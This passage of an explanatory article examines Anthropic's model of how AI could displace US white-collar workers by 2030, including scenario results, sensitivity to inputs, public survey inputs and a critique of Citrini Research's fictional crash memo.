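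| Share of their staff shortfall that other employers advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Wage stickiness (ξ) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If 3 percent of the laid-off cognitive workers still without a job found one elsewhere each month, half of the original group would still be without one after nearly two years, even if builders and care homes had unlimited vacancies.

The speed at which other employers advertise jobs represents their capacity to recruit and train people. Korinek and colleagues call it an assumption and offer no data for it. The speed increases from the modest to the extreme scenario, which reduces unemployment in the harsher ones. Faster advertising helps less than it might seem to in the extreme scenario, because the switching discount limits hiring more than advertising speed does. By 2030 in that scenario, the other occupations have far more openings than effective searchers,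 while about a tenth of the labour force consists of unemployed former cognitive workers.

Anthropic also asked 10,980 US adults how long someone who lost a job to AI in 2030 would take to find one in a new occupation. The typical answer was about eight months. Anthropic converts this to a discount of 0.064, which lies between its substantial and extreme values. The survey measures public expectations, and most respondents have presumably never made such a switch.

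### How quickly pay falls

Economists disagree on the value of wage stickiness, and the evidence depends on whose pay they study. People who keep their jobs rarely take a pay cut, and inflation alone would take a decade to erode their pay enough to close a large gap. This suggests a stickiness of about 0.9. Pay is much more flexible for people who change jobs. The wages of new hires move almost one for one with productivity, and displaced workers who find new jobs earn 10 to 20 percent less than before.

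Korinek and colleagues chose 0.5 because they expect AI to be a large, visible and permanent shock, and pay has fallen under such pressure before. Pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020. Between 2021 and 2023, real pay fell by several percent because prices rose faster than wages.

The extreme scenario does not require many employers to cut salaries in dollars. Cognitive pay ends up 11.5 percent below its no-AI path, but wages on that path grow by 1.67 percent a year after inflation, so real cognitive pay falls only about 6 percent from its mid-2026 level. Rainey reported that hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year to November 2026 while prices rose 3.7 percent. At that rate of inflation, a two-year pay freeze would lower real pay by about 7 percent. Many firms have frozen pay for that long, so 0.5 is not an unreasonable choice, although a freeze across most white-collar employers at once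 would be unusual.

Pay for existing staff and new hires may also diverge, which a single cognitive wage cannot show. If firms protect their current staff's salaries but offer newcomers less, the average wage would fall slowly while young people took most of the cut.

### Results for 2030

The table gives the position at the start of 2030.

| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
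|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
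| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Few people would notice the modest scenario in the unemployment statistics. The substantial scenario raises the unemployment rate among cognitive workers by more than half, but from a low starting point. According to Anthropic's plain-language page, about 2.5 of every 100 workers are displaced from knowledge work by 2030 in what appears to be this scenario. Of these, 1.8 have moved to other occupations and 0.7 still need to move. Overall unemployment of 4.6 percent would be lower than in most years since the 1970s.

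Before AI's effects, about 60 of every 100 people in the labour force have cognitive jobs, 36 have other jobs and 4 are unemployed. In the extreme scenario, those numbers change to 47, 41 and 12 by 2030. Of the 13 people who leave cognitive jobs, 5 find other work and 8 become unemployed. This fits NPR's summary that nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones.

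By the same arithmetic, unemployment among people from the other occupations falls from 5.4 percent to about 4 percent, because employers in those occupations are short of staff. These workers' pay rises by a third, while total pay for cognitive workers drops by 31 percent. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would restore cognitive workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. They add that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to technological change.

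The paper compares the extreme scenario's 11.9 percent unemployment rate with past recessions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* (2024) gives annual averages of 9.3 percent for 2009, 9.6 percent for 2010 and 8.1 percent for 2020. The 11.9 percent is higher than all of these, and higher than the post-war annual high of 9.7 percent in 1982. But it is the rate at a single point in time, and annual averages smooth out the worst months. According to *Historical Unemployment Rates in the United States Since 1948*, the monthly rate reached 14.8 percent in April 2020.

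The recoveries after those peaks are a better guide to how bad 11.9 percent would be. Unemployment was already down to an average of 5.3 percent in 2021, because many people who lost work in the pandemic could return when businesses reopened. After 2010, the annual average did not fall below 6 percent until 2015. Recovery in the extreme scenario would probably be slower still, since the old jobs would not come back and the unemployed would need new occupations. The rate is also still rising when the scenario ends in 2030.

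### Checking the 3.8 percent baseline

The model starts from unemployment of 3.8 percent, but the official average for 2025 was 4.3 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* counts 7.3 million unemployed people in a labour force of 170.8 million. Korinek and colleagues describe the 3.8 percent as the normal search pool, taken from the same survey, but don't explain the difference.

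The gap seems to come from unemployed people who have never had a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment* lists 770,000 of them in 2025. Leaving them out of both the unemployed and the labour force gives a rate of about 3.8 percent. Leaving them out makes sense in a model where every unemployed person comes from one of the two occupation groups, since someone looking for a first job comes from neither.

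The model's split between the two groups is also close to the official counts by last occupation. Unemployed people from cognitive jobs make up 1.76 percent of the labour force in the model and about 1.9 percent in the official counts. For those from other jobs, the figures are 2.08 percent and about 2.0 percent.

The scenarios' unemployment rates are therefore about half a point lower than the equivalent official rates. If the number of first-time job seekers stayed the same, the headline rate would be roughly 5.1 percent in the substantial scenario and 12.4 percent in the extreme one.

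Unfilled vacancies would probably hurt people who have not started work yet, but in the model, newcomers to the labour force enter jobs and unemployment in the same proportions as everyone already there. In the extreme scenario, a new graduate is therefore as likely to have a white-collar job as the average person in the labour force, even in months when no white-collar employer is hiring.

### What happens to people who lose their jobs

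The best recent evidence on displaced workers is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), which reports survey data on jobs people lost from 2023 to 2025 because an employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished their position. These losses affected 7.4 million people, or a little over 4 percent of the labour force. Of the 3.3 million who had held the job for at least three years, 66.1 percent were working again in January 2026, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labour force.

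White-collar workers fared about as well as others. Among people from sales and office jobs, 69.2 percent were back in work. The figure was 65.3 percent for those from management and the professions, the same share as for production and transport workers. Age made a larger difference. Among people aged 25 to 54, 72.9 percent had found work, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64.

The survey shows worse results on pay. Among those who had lost a full-time job and found another, only 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. The survey does not identify the cause, and there is no reason to assume it was AI, but it shows that displaced workers can do worse on pay while the overall unemployment rate stays close to 4 percent.

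Korinek and colleagues cite studies from 1993 to 2023 that also found lasting losses, with displaced workers' pay falling by 10 to 20 percent. They report that the losses fall mainly on people who change occupation. One explanation is that much of a worker's value is specific to an occupation, so a claims adjuster who becomes a plumber starts again near the bottom.

The model includes none of this. A displaced worker who moves to the other group immediately earns what everyone there earns, with no loss for inexperience. In the extreme scenario, the former claims adjuster earns about 50 percent more than the colleagues who kept their jobs, whereas the evidence suggests a pay cut, at least for the first few years. The paper's caveats include this omission. The 33.6 percent rise in other occupations' pay should therefore not be read as what displaced office workers would receive.

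The model also does not account for how long someone has been out of work. A person who has searched for two years has the same chance of being hired next month as someone laid off last week, provided both come from the same group. If employers avoid people with long gaps in their careers, some of the unemployed in the extreme scenario would stay out of work well after the economy had adjusted.

### Where the unemployment figure could be too low or too high

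In the model, lost income does not reduce spending. Normally, when laid-off professionals cut back, restaurants and builders lose customers and lay off staff. The model omits this effect because demand for other workers depends only on total output and those workers' wage. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a downturn in which layoffs and spending cuts reinforce each other. If a recession accompanied the displacement, unemployment would be higher than their figures.

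Other omissions work in the opposite direction. In the model, everyone who changes occupation group becomes unemployed first. In practice, many people move straight from one job to another, and a developer who expects to be laid off in a year may retrain while still employed. More people can do this when they have more warning.

The largest effect on the measured rate comes from people who stop looking for work, whom the model still counts as unemployed. In the displacement survey, nearly half of those without a new job had left the labour force, some of them to retire. If the 8 extra unemployed people per 100 in the extreme scenario divided the same way, between three and four of them would no longer count as unemployed. The unemployment rate would then be about 8.5 percent instead of 11.9 percent, although the same number of people would be out of work.

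## Anthropic's model with its inputs changed

Korinek and colleagues always change the five AI inputs together in their scenarios. They separately vary only the supply of capital and the stickiness of pay, so a reader can't tell from the paper's tables which AI input accounts for the loss of more than a fifth of white-collar jobs.

The paper's exact formula for cognitive employment makes it possible to find out by hand. If people did 100 units of work before AI, the number they lose is

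units lost = 100 × m × d × [1 − ρψ − (1 − ψ) × e^(−(1 − σ)a)]

If firms in the extreme scenario used AI for 20 percent of the work within its reach instead of 60 percent, people would lose 9.3 units instead of 28. The other occupations' 37.6 units would then make up 41.5 percent of the 90.7 that remain, so cognitive occupations' share of workers would fall from 62.4 percent to 58.5 percent, a relative decline of 6.2 percent.

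This result is not in the paper, and neither are the others below that come from putting new values into its formulas. They show where cognitive employment would end up once everyone had moved to new work. The corresponding figures for the three scenarios are falls of 0.8, 4.8 and 23.4 percent. None of these is an unemployment rate, which would require a month-by-month simulation of hiring, pay and job search to calculate.

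### One input at a time

The table swaps a single input between the extreme and modest scenarios and leaves the rest alone.

| Input swapped (extreme value / modest value) | Cognitive jobs, extreme scenario with the modest value | Cognitive jobs, modest scenario with the extreme value |
|---|---|---|
| None | −23.4% | −0.8% |
| Productivity gain (0.80 / 0.30) | −22.8% | −1.0% |
| Automation share (0.90 / 0.50) | −15.0% | −1.1% |
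| New-task ratio (0 / 0.50) | −10.2% | −1.4% |
| Reach (0.50 / 0.20) | −7.6% | −2.0% |
| Adoption share (0.60 / 0.20) | −6.2% | −2.4% |

No single change to the modest scenario produces large job losses. Even with extreme adoption, it loses only half as many cognitive jobs as the substantial scenario. In the extreme scenario, however, moving any one input except the productivity gain to its modest value removes at least a third of the loss. If AI creates one new task for every two it automates and the other inputs stay at their extreme values, the loss is less than half as large.

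The ranking partly reflects how much each input varies between the paper's scenarios, since adoption differs by a factor of three and the automation share by a factor of less than two. Halving each input in the extreme scenario is a fairer comparison. Halving either reach or adoption gives a fall of 9.8 percent. Halving the automation share gives a fall of 14.1 percent, because AI would still assist with the work it no longer did alone, and assistance also frees some workers. Halving the productivity gain gives a fall of 22.9 percent.

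Job losses also grow faster than the inputs. If firms in the extreme scenario used AI for 80 percent of the work within its reach instead of 60 percent, cognitive employment would fall by 35.9 percent. Raising adoption by a third would increase job losses by about half. As the work left for people shrinks, the other occupations' fixed 37.6 units become a larger share of it, and each further unit lost moves more people out of cognitive jobs. A small difference in assumed adoption therefore changes the result much more at the extreme end than at the modest end.

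### Widespread use and replacement together

Korinek and colleagues divide their inputs into two groups. Reach, adoption and the productivity gain describe the pace of AI. The automation share, the new-task ratio and the delays in finding new work describe how disruptive a given amount of AI is.

If reach and adoption in the modest scenario rise to their extreme values, cognitive jobs fall by 6.4 percent instead of 0.8 percent. If reach and adoption stay at their modest values, but AI automates 90 percent of the work it does and creates no new tasks, the fall is 2.3 percent. Making all four changes at once gives a fall of 22.8 percent, compared with about 8 percent if the two separate increases are added to the original 0.8 percent.

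The reason is that the changes multiply. Between the modest and extreme scenarios, the share of work done with AI rises from 4 to 30 percent, a factor of 7.5. Each unit of that work also takes nearly three times as much work away from people, because AI does more of it alone and no new tasks make up for the loss. Together, the two changes mean that people lose about 21 times as much work.

A person can therefore be very bullish about AI and still expect fairly small job losses. Someone who expects half of all work to be within AI's reach by 2030, and firms to use it for most of that work, gets job losses of 6 to 9 percent if AI assists workers as often as it replaces them and also creates some new tasks. Someone who expects AI to replace people almost every time, but firms to be slow to use it, gets about 2 percent.

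It also affects which data would be informative. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly capabilities improve, how quickly the technology spreads and how large the productivity gains are. Even if all three matched the extreme scenario, the long-run fall in cognitive jobs could be anywhere from 8.6 to 23.4 percent, depending on whether the automation share and the new-task ratio were at their modest or extreme values. The paper's closing list of things economists can measure omits both of these inputs, though it includes how long displaced workers take to find a job.

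### What the productivity gain changes

In the extreme scenario, the productivity gain hardly affects the number of jobs, because nine tenths of AI's work replaces people outright, however small the gain. The gain matters more if AI mostly assists people. With an automation share of 0.1 and the other inputs as in the extreme scenario, 4.4 percent of cognitive jobs are lost at a gain of 0.30 and 8.1 percent at a gain of 0.80.

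The paper's equations can also be solved for an economy in which everyone has found work. With the extreme scenario's inputs, GDP is then about 43 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and the average wage is about 6.5 percent higher. The published GDP figure is lower, at 32.4 percent, because some people in that scenario are unemployed and produce nothing. If the gain is 0.30 instead of 0.80, GDP with everyone in work is still about 31 percent higher than without AI, but the average wage is about 9 percent lower.

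GDP holds up in that case because firms add more than 60 percent to the capital stock to run all the automated work, but the higher price of equipment holds wages down. Almost as many office workers would have to change occupation as with excellent AI, and their new jobs would pay less. Weak AI would protect workers only if firms also used it less. That might happen in practice, since firms have less reason to adopt something that saves them little, but the model treats adoption and the size of the gain as separate inputs.

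### When cheaper office work creates office jobs

Whether cognitive employment can grow depends on the task substitution elasticity (σ), which is 0.5 in every scenario. Customers spend more in total on the work that AI makes cheaper only if σ is above 1.

The table shows the change in cognitive jobs for different combinations of σ and the automation share. Everything else is as in the extreme scenario, so AI creates no new tasks.

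| Share of AI's work that it does alone | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | −23.4% | −22.3% | −18.3% |
| 50 percent | −15.0% | −10.6% | +2.0% |
| 10 percent | −8.1% | −1.9% | +13.9% |

If AI does nearly everything alone, customers' response makes little difference to employment. Clients may order three times as many contract reviews, but AI does the extra reviews too. If lawyers do the reviews with AI's help, the extra orders create work for them. Cognitive employment starts to grow once σ exceeds about 1.13 with an automation share of 0.1, about 1.9 with a share of 0.5, and almost 4 with a share of 0.9, which is far from any value the paper considers.

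Charles Jones, one of the paper's co-authors, has argued elsewhere for a low σ. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks in an economy "weak links", because even if some are in unlimited supply, the scarcest of the others limits total output. They cite Young's 2025 estimate of about 0.4–0.5 for how readily firms substitute between capital and labour. Korinek and colleagues describe this kind of evidence as putting a bound on σ, and Jones and Tonetti assume a value below 0.5.

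That evidence is fairly good for the economy as a whole, but it does not settle how people respond to cheaper office work. A small business that could never afford a lawyer might start using one if legal advice cost half as much. Economy-wide figures on machines and workers are little help in estimating how many such customers there are.

The growth in the bottom right of the table is not a credible forecast either. The model has one σ for everything, so a value of 2 means that buyers also readily swap roof repairs for legal advice. As office work gets cheaper, they do this on a huge scale, and the other occupations lose 23 percent of their jobs. A better model would have at least a low elasticity between office work and everything else, and a separate one for how much more of a particular service people buy when its price falls, which could be above 1 for software and below 1 for tax returns.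 Until someone builds that in, the claim that AI shrinks office employment is fairly safe if AI mostly replaces people, but largely an assumption if AI mostly assists them.

Demand matters for growth too. According to Fortune, the economist Ben Moll, who commented on a draft of Anthropic's paper, lists five conditions for an AI growth explosion. They include that people keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, and that there is enough demand to absorb all the new output. The model assumes the second of these two.

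### If office pay falls faster or slower

Korinek and colleagues vary wage stickiness from 0, where cognitive pay adjusts immediately, to 0.9, where about half of the adjustment remains after seven years.

| Extreme scenario, start of 2030 | Stickiness 0 | 0.5 (main results) | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 21.7% | 24.0% |
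| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −1.3% | −21.5% | −25.9% | −28.5% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with the no-AI path | −42.2% | −11.5% | −2.9% | +2.8% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with the no-AI path | +70.1% | +33.6% | +25.8% | +21.1% |
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | +36.6% | +32.4% | +30.5% | +29.2% |

The amount of AI is the same in every column, but overall unemployment ranges from below normal to higher than in any post-war recession before the pandemic. In 2030, office workers are harmed mostly by lower pay in the first column and mostly by lost jobs in the last.

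The first column is hard to believe. Cognitive pay is 42 percent lower than it would have been without AI and pay elsewhere is 70 percent higher, yet cognitive employment is down by only 1.3 percent, when in the long run it has to fall by 23.4 percent. This happens because people in the model can change occupation group only by becoming unemployed first, and the rate at which they leave their jobs depends on their chance of finding another one, not on what it pays. Real accountants would surely start retraining as electricians before the pay gap got that wide. The 3.1 percent unemployment rate is therefore better read as the result of pay absorbing the whole shock than as a likely outcome.

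In the last column, cognitive jobs have already fallen below their long-run level. With so many people out of work, the economy produces less than it could, so firms need fewer office workers. Some of these jobs would come back as the unemployed found work elsewhere.

Office workers as a group lose less of their total earnings when pay is sticky, but the loss falls on those without jobs instead of on everyone. Their total earnings (pay multiplied by jobs) fall by about 43 percent with no stickiness, 31 percent at 0.5 and 27 percent at 0.9.

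Evidence from people who stay in the same job suggests a stickiness value near 0.9. At that value, unemployment in the extreme scenario is 3.3 percentage points higher than in the main results. The effect is much smaller when AI displaces fewer people. In the substantial scenario, raising stickiness from 0.5 to 0.9 increases overall unemployment from 4.6 to 5.2 percent.

### If equipment is harder to come by

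The other input that Korinek and colleagues vary, the capital supply elasticity (ε), changes pay but not the long-run number of cognitive jobs. In the last column of the table, investors worldwide supply as much equipment as firms want without asking for a higher return.

| Start of 2030 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 (main results) | ε = 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Extreme scenario* | | | | |
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
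| Average wage, compared with the no-AI path | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Capital stock, compared with the no-AI path | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |
| Owners' yearly return (6.5% without AI) | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| *Substantial scenario* | | | | |
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Average wage, compared with the no-AI path | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |

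In the extreme scenario, the average wage can end up 9.2 percent below its no-AI path or 30 percent above it, depending only on how easily firms get equipment. Wages without AI would have grown by about 6 percent between mid-2026 and 2030, so the 9.2 percent shortfall would leave average pay roughly 4 percent lower than in mid-2026, after inflation, even though the economy would be a fifth larger than it would be without AI.

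No elasticity in the table restores the labour share. Even with unlimited capital at an unchanged return, workers receive 49 percent of income in the extreme scenario instead of 60 percent. They are still much better off in that case because total income is much larger.

The paper also uses ε to build an example of the "so-so" automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. Reach, adoption and the productivity gain are as in the substantial scenario, the automation share, the new-task ratio and the switching discount take their extreme values, and ε is 1. GDP in 2030 is then 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent. Total labour income is lower than on the no-AI path by 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP, which is about 7 percent of what workers would have earned. Owners of capital receive all of the growth plus the income workers lose, so their income is more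 than a quarter higher than on the no-AI path.

Restoring cognitive workers' income would also take much more of the GDP gain, 84 percent compared with a little over a third in the extreme scenario. The formula for cognitive jobs gives a long-run fall of 7.5 percent, only a third of the fall in the extreme scenario. A government that watched only the number of lost jobs would therefore rank this mix as much milder, even though workers as a whole lose income in it and roughly break even in the extreme scenario. Each of the mix's values lies within the paper's ranges, so it deserves more attention than its footnote in the paper.

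### Inputs chosen by the public

Korinek and colleagues also ran the model on inputs from their survey of 10,980 US adults instead of inputs they had picked themselves. The polling firm Morning Consult ran the survey in August 2026 and weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, gender, education, race, region and income. The survey had one question for each of four AI inputs and one for the switching discount.

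| Input | What the survey asked | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Which of eight tasks will AI do as well as a skilled professional by 2030? | 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Adoption share | Of the tasks AI can do, what share will people regularly use it for at work? | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.61 |
| Automation share | For each of five tasks, will AI do it alone or with a worker? | 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.65 |
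| Productivity gain | How long does a suitable task take with AI, compared with without it? | 0.44 | 0.09 to 1.02 |
| Switching discount | How many months will a worker displaced by AI need to find a job in a new occupation? | 0.064 | 0.025 to 0.111 |

The eight tasks used to measure reach range from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, with bookkeeping, a tax return, a contract, a software product, a published scientific study and running an online business with no staff in between. Each task a respondent ticks adds about 12 percent of knowledge work, up to 95 percent. The median respondent ticks six, which gives 71 percent of knowledge work, or 44 percent of all work. The scale is crude, since a Nobel-level discovery adds as much reach as routine emails do. Respondents are also split on the harder tasks. For example, 39 percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery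 by 2030, and 40 percent say it never will.

For the automation share, a task counts as 1 if AI does it alone, a half if AI mostly does it while workers check it, and 0 if workers mostly do it with AI's help. For the productivity gain, an answer of "about half the time" becomes the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. About 30 percent of respondents said AI saves no time on a task that suits it, while 49 percent said it at least halves the time.

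The authors then ran the model separately for each person who had given a usable answer to all five questions. That left 3,259 people, under a third of the sample. The survey had randomly assigned respondents to questions about either 2027 or 2030, and only the 2030 answers fit the scenarios. The authors also excluded people who answered "not sure" to any of the five questions.

| Start of 2030, implied by the answers | Median | Middle half of respondents | Substantial scenario |
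|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | +8.6% | +3% to +19% | +8.3% |
| Average wage, compared with the no-AI path | +2.6% | 0 to +13% | +2.1% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −4.2% | −9% to −1% | −3.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 4.6% | 3% to 8% | 4.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 4.6% | 4% to 6% | 4.6% |

The model calculates these outcomes from survey respondents' answers about AI. Respondents did not forecast the outcomes themselves, and a respondent might be surprised by the unemployment rate the model derives from their answers.

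The median result is very close to the substantial scenario, but its inputs differ. The public expects AI to reach more work than in the scenario but to replace people less often, and these two differences roughly cancel out. The close match does little to support the scenario, because quite different inputs can produce the same fall in employment.

If someone's answers were at the upper quartile for reach, adoption, the automation share and the productivity gain all at once, the formula would give a long-run fall in cognitive jobs of nearly 18 percent. But only a quarter of respondents gave answers that imply a fall of more than about 9 percent by 2030. People who expect a lot from AI in one respect often expect less in another, so few give high answers on all four. Anthropic estimates that around 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

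The company's web page also gives slightly higher figures for the typical respondent than the paper does, with GDP 10 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment around 5 percent. This is probably because they define the typical respondent differently. The paper runs each respondent's answers through the model and takes the median result. Running the median answer to each question through the model gives a larger effect, with a long-run fall in cognitive jobs of 5.3 percent by the formula.

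Some of the mapping is open to doubt. It uses the answers about time savings as the productivity gain in 2030, but that question concerns today's AI, so this assumes no improvement in between. A more serious problem is that the answers on reach depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a separate question, employed people estimated what share of their own working hours goes to tasks that AI will do about as well as they can by 2030. The median answer among cognitive workers was 27 percent, far below the 71 percent from the list of tasks. Using 27 percent would put reach at 0.17, below even the modest scenario, and cut the long-run fall in cognitive jobs from 5.3 to 1.9 percent.

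It is not obvious which answer to trust. People know their own work much better than they know contract law or laboratory science, which is a reason to trust the lower figure, but they may be reluctant to think of themselves as replaceable.

The survey also had no questions about new tasks, wage stickiness, capital supply or how quickly other employers advertise jobs. For these, every respondent's run uses the substantial scenario's values, so the table understates the range of outcomes. With the median answers, the long-run fall would be 6.8 percent if there were no new tasks and 3.8 percent if there were one new task for every two that AI automates.

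## Scenarios told as stories: Citrini and the UK government

Anthropic's model leaves out the downturn in which layoffs and spending cuts reinforce each other. That downturn drives the plot of *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, a fictional memo that the investment research firm Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026. The memo is addressed to clients, dated 30 June 2028, and looks back on a crash. Alap Shah of the firm LOTUS contributed the idea. In the preface, Citrini describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction", and it attached no probability to the scenario.

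On the memo's date, US unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak.

### From software contracts to a crash

| Date in the memo | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | AI coding tools improve sharply |
| Mid-2026 | Companies threaten to build their own software and win large discounts |
| October 2026 | The S&P 500 nears 8,000 while US job openings fall below 5.5 million |
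| Early 2027 | AI agents start shopping on people's behalf, cutting fees and commissions |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The economy is in recession |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefit jump to 487,000; loans to software companies start to default |
| November 2027 | Financial markets crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent; San Francisco house prices are 11 percent lower than a year earlier |

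The story begins with office software, where customers can bargain hard because they could build a copy with AI. The memo then turns to ServiceNow, a real company that charges per user. Its clients lay off 15 percent of their staff and cancel 15 percent of their licences. ServiceNow responds by cutting 15 percent of its own staff and spending the savings on AI.

The trouble reaches the financial system through loans. Private lenders had financed takeovers of software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing. Part of the money came from life insurers, and so from ordinary savers. The memo's narrator worries most about the $13 trillion of US home loans, which borrowers with excellent credit records took out expecting to keep their salaries. In June 2028 most borrowers are still paying, but if they stop, the narrator expects shares to fall about as far as in the 2008 financial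 crisis, when they lost 57 percent.

On Monday 23 February 2026, the day after publication, the S&P 500 closed down about 1 percent and the Dow Jones 1.7 percent, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Shares in companies that the memo named fell much further. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* lists falls of 7.2 percent for American Express, 8.8 percent for Capital One and 8.9 percent for the investment firm KKR.

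The memo was only one cause of the market dip. Investors were also reacting to tariffs and to news that another investment firm, Blue Owl, was limiting withdrawals. IBM fell 13 percent, which traders put down to an announcement that Claude could modernise old business software. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip caused partly by a self-published work of fiction.

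The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, doubted that the memo told professional analysts anything new about these companies. He thought traders had all got scared together and sold the shares it mentioned. That seems right, so the price falls are evidence of how nervous investors were, not of whether the memo's economics are sound.

### One round of the spiral

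The memo centres on a feedback loop that Citrini Research says has "no natural brake". As AI improves, companies need fewer people. The people they lay off spend less, so companies that sell to them lose revenue. Those companies then protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more staff.

As an invented example of how large one round could be, suppose AI moves 3 percent of GDP from wages to profits, and workers spend 70 cents of each dollar of income while owners spend 30. Workers then cut their spending by 2.1 percent of GDP and owners raise theirs by 0.9 percent, so firms' sales fall by 1.2 percent of GDP.

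Lower sales reduce incomes, which leads to a second round of spending cuts. If workers and owners share the loss in proportion to their incomes, they cut spending by about 53 cents for each dollar they lose. Each round is therefore only about half the size of the last, which limits the total loss. The second round takes away another 0.6 percent of GDP and the third another 0.3 percent, and all the rounds together come to about 2.5 percent.

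The spiral could continue without limit only if firms also automated more when their sales fell. With these numbers, every 1 percent of GDP in lost sales would have to make firms move another 1.2 percent of GDP from wages to profits. A recession would then have to cause as much automation as the AI advance that started it, which is hard to believe.

A spiral that stops can still do a lot of damage. In the memo, labour's share of GDP drops from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2028. By the same arithmetic, that drop would cut output by nearly 8 percent, about twice the fall in the US recession of 2008–09. If nothing replaced the lost spending, 10.2 percent unemployment would not be absurd.

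The memo's claim about office workers' spending is weaker. In Citrini Research's scenario, a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending, on things like holidays and restaurant meals, by 3 to 4 percent. Citrini Research also says white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of that spending. If 2 percent of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent.

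Reaching 3 or 4 percent would require that the people losing their jobs had been spending more than twice as much as the average office worker, or that those still employed cut back too. The memo includes both effects. Nervous professionals might well save more, but so far the clearest sign of AI in the job market is weaker hiring of young people, who earn and spend less than senior workers.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which every firm sees a slump coming and automates anyway. A firm that replaces its staff keeps the whole cost saving, while other companies bear most of the lost sales, because its former employees did most of their spending there. In the model, a tax on each automated task, equal to the damage done to other firms, solves the problem. A tax on capital income doesn't, because it doesn't change the incentive to automate one more task.

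### Where the money goes instead

Published replies to Citrini are mostly about what happens to the money that firms no longer pay in wages. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects that the memo "freezes the economy at step one". He says it has workers losing income and spending less, but leaves out what happens to the price of the services they used to provide.

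The memo describes many falling prices. Software suppliers undercut one another, delivery apps lose their margins, and the commission for a home buyer's agent drops from 2.5–3 percent of the price to under 1 percent, which saves at least $7,500 on a $500,000 house. The memo counts these cuts as lost revenue for companies but hardly accounts for the money customers save.

If firms in the example passed on their whole saving through lower prices, and workers and owners benefited in proportion to their incomes, the first-round gap would shrink from 1.2 to about 0.5 percent of GDP. But prices may take time to fall, and lower prices wouldn't reduce a laid-off product manager's mortgage payment.

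In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that there is no demand problem because rapid progress would create incredible new things to buy. This is a good reason to expect people with money to spend more, but a weaker reason to expect it of people who have lost their salaries. If new products led owners to spend 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 30, the gap would halve to 0.6 percent.

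Owners can also invest their profits. The trading firm Citadel Securities' reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), points out that profits get reinvested, distributed, taxed or spent. AI investment was already about $650 billion a year, or 2 percent of US GDP. Investing another 1.2 percent of GDP would close the gap in the example if the equipment came from American suppliers.

The memo tries to answer this reply in advance with the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI spending rises while its total spending falls. But half of the $30 million taken from wages goes to AI suppliers, who use some of it to pay for chips, electricity and buildings. The effect on demand depends on what the suppliers do with the remainder and what the company does with the $15 million it saves.

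Citadel Securities also argues from national accounting that measured output always has a buyer, so it can't rise while total demand collapses. That is a fair objection to the memo's "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. But it doesn't rule out the later part of the story, where GDP falls, because productivity can rise while output falls if enough people are out of work.

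### What central banks could do

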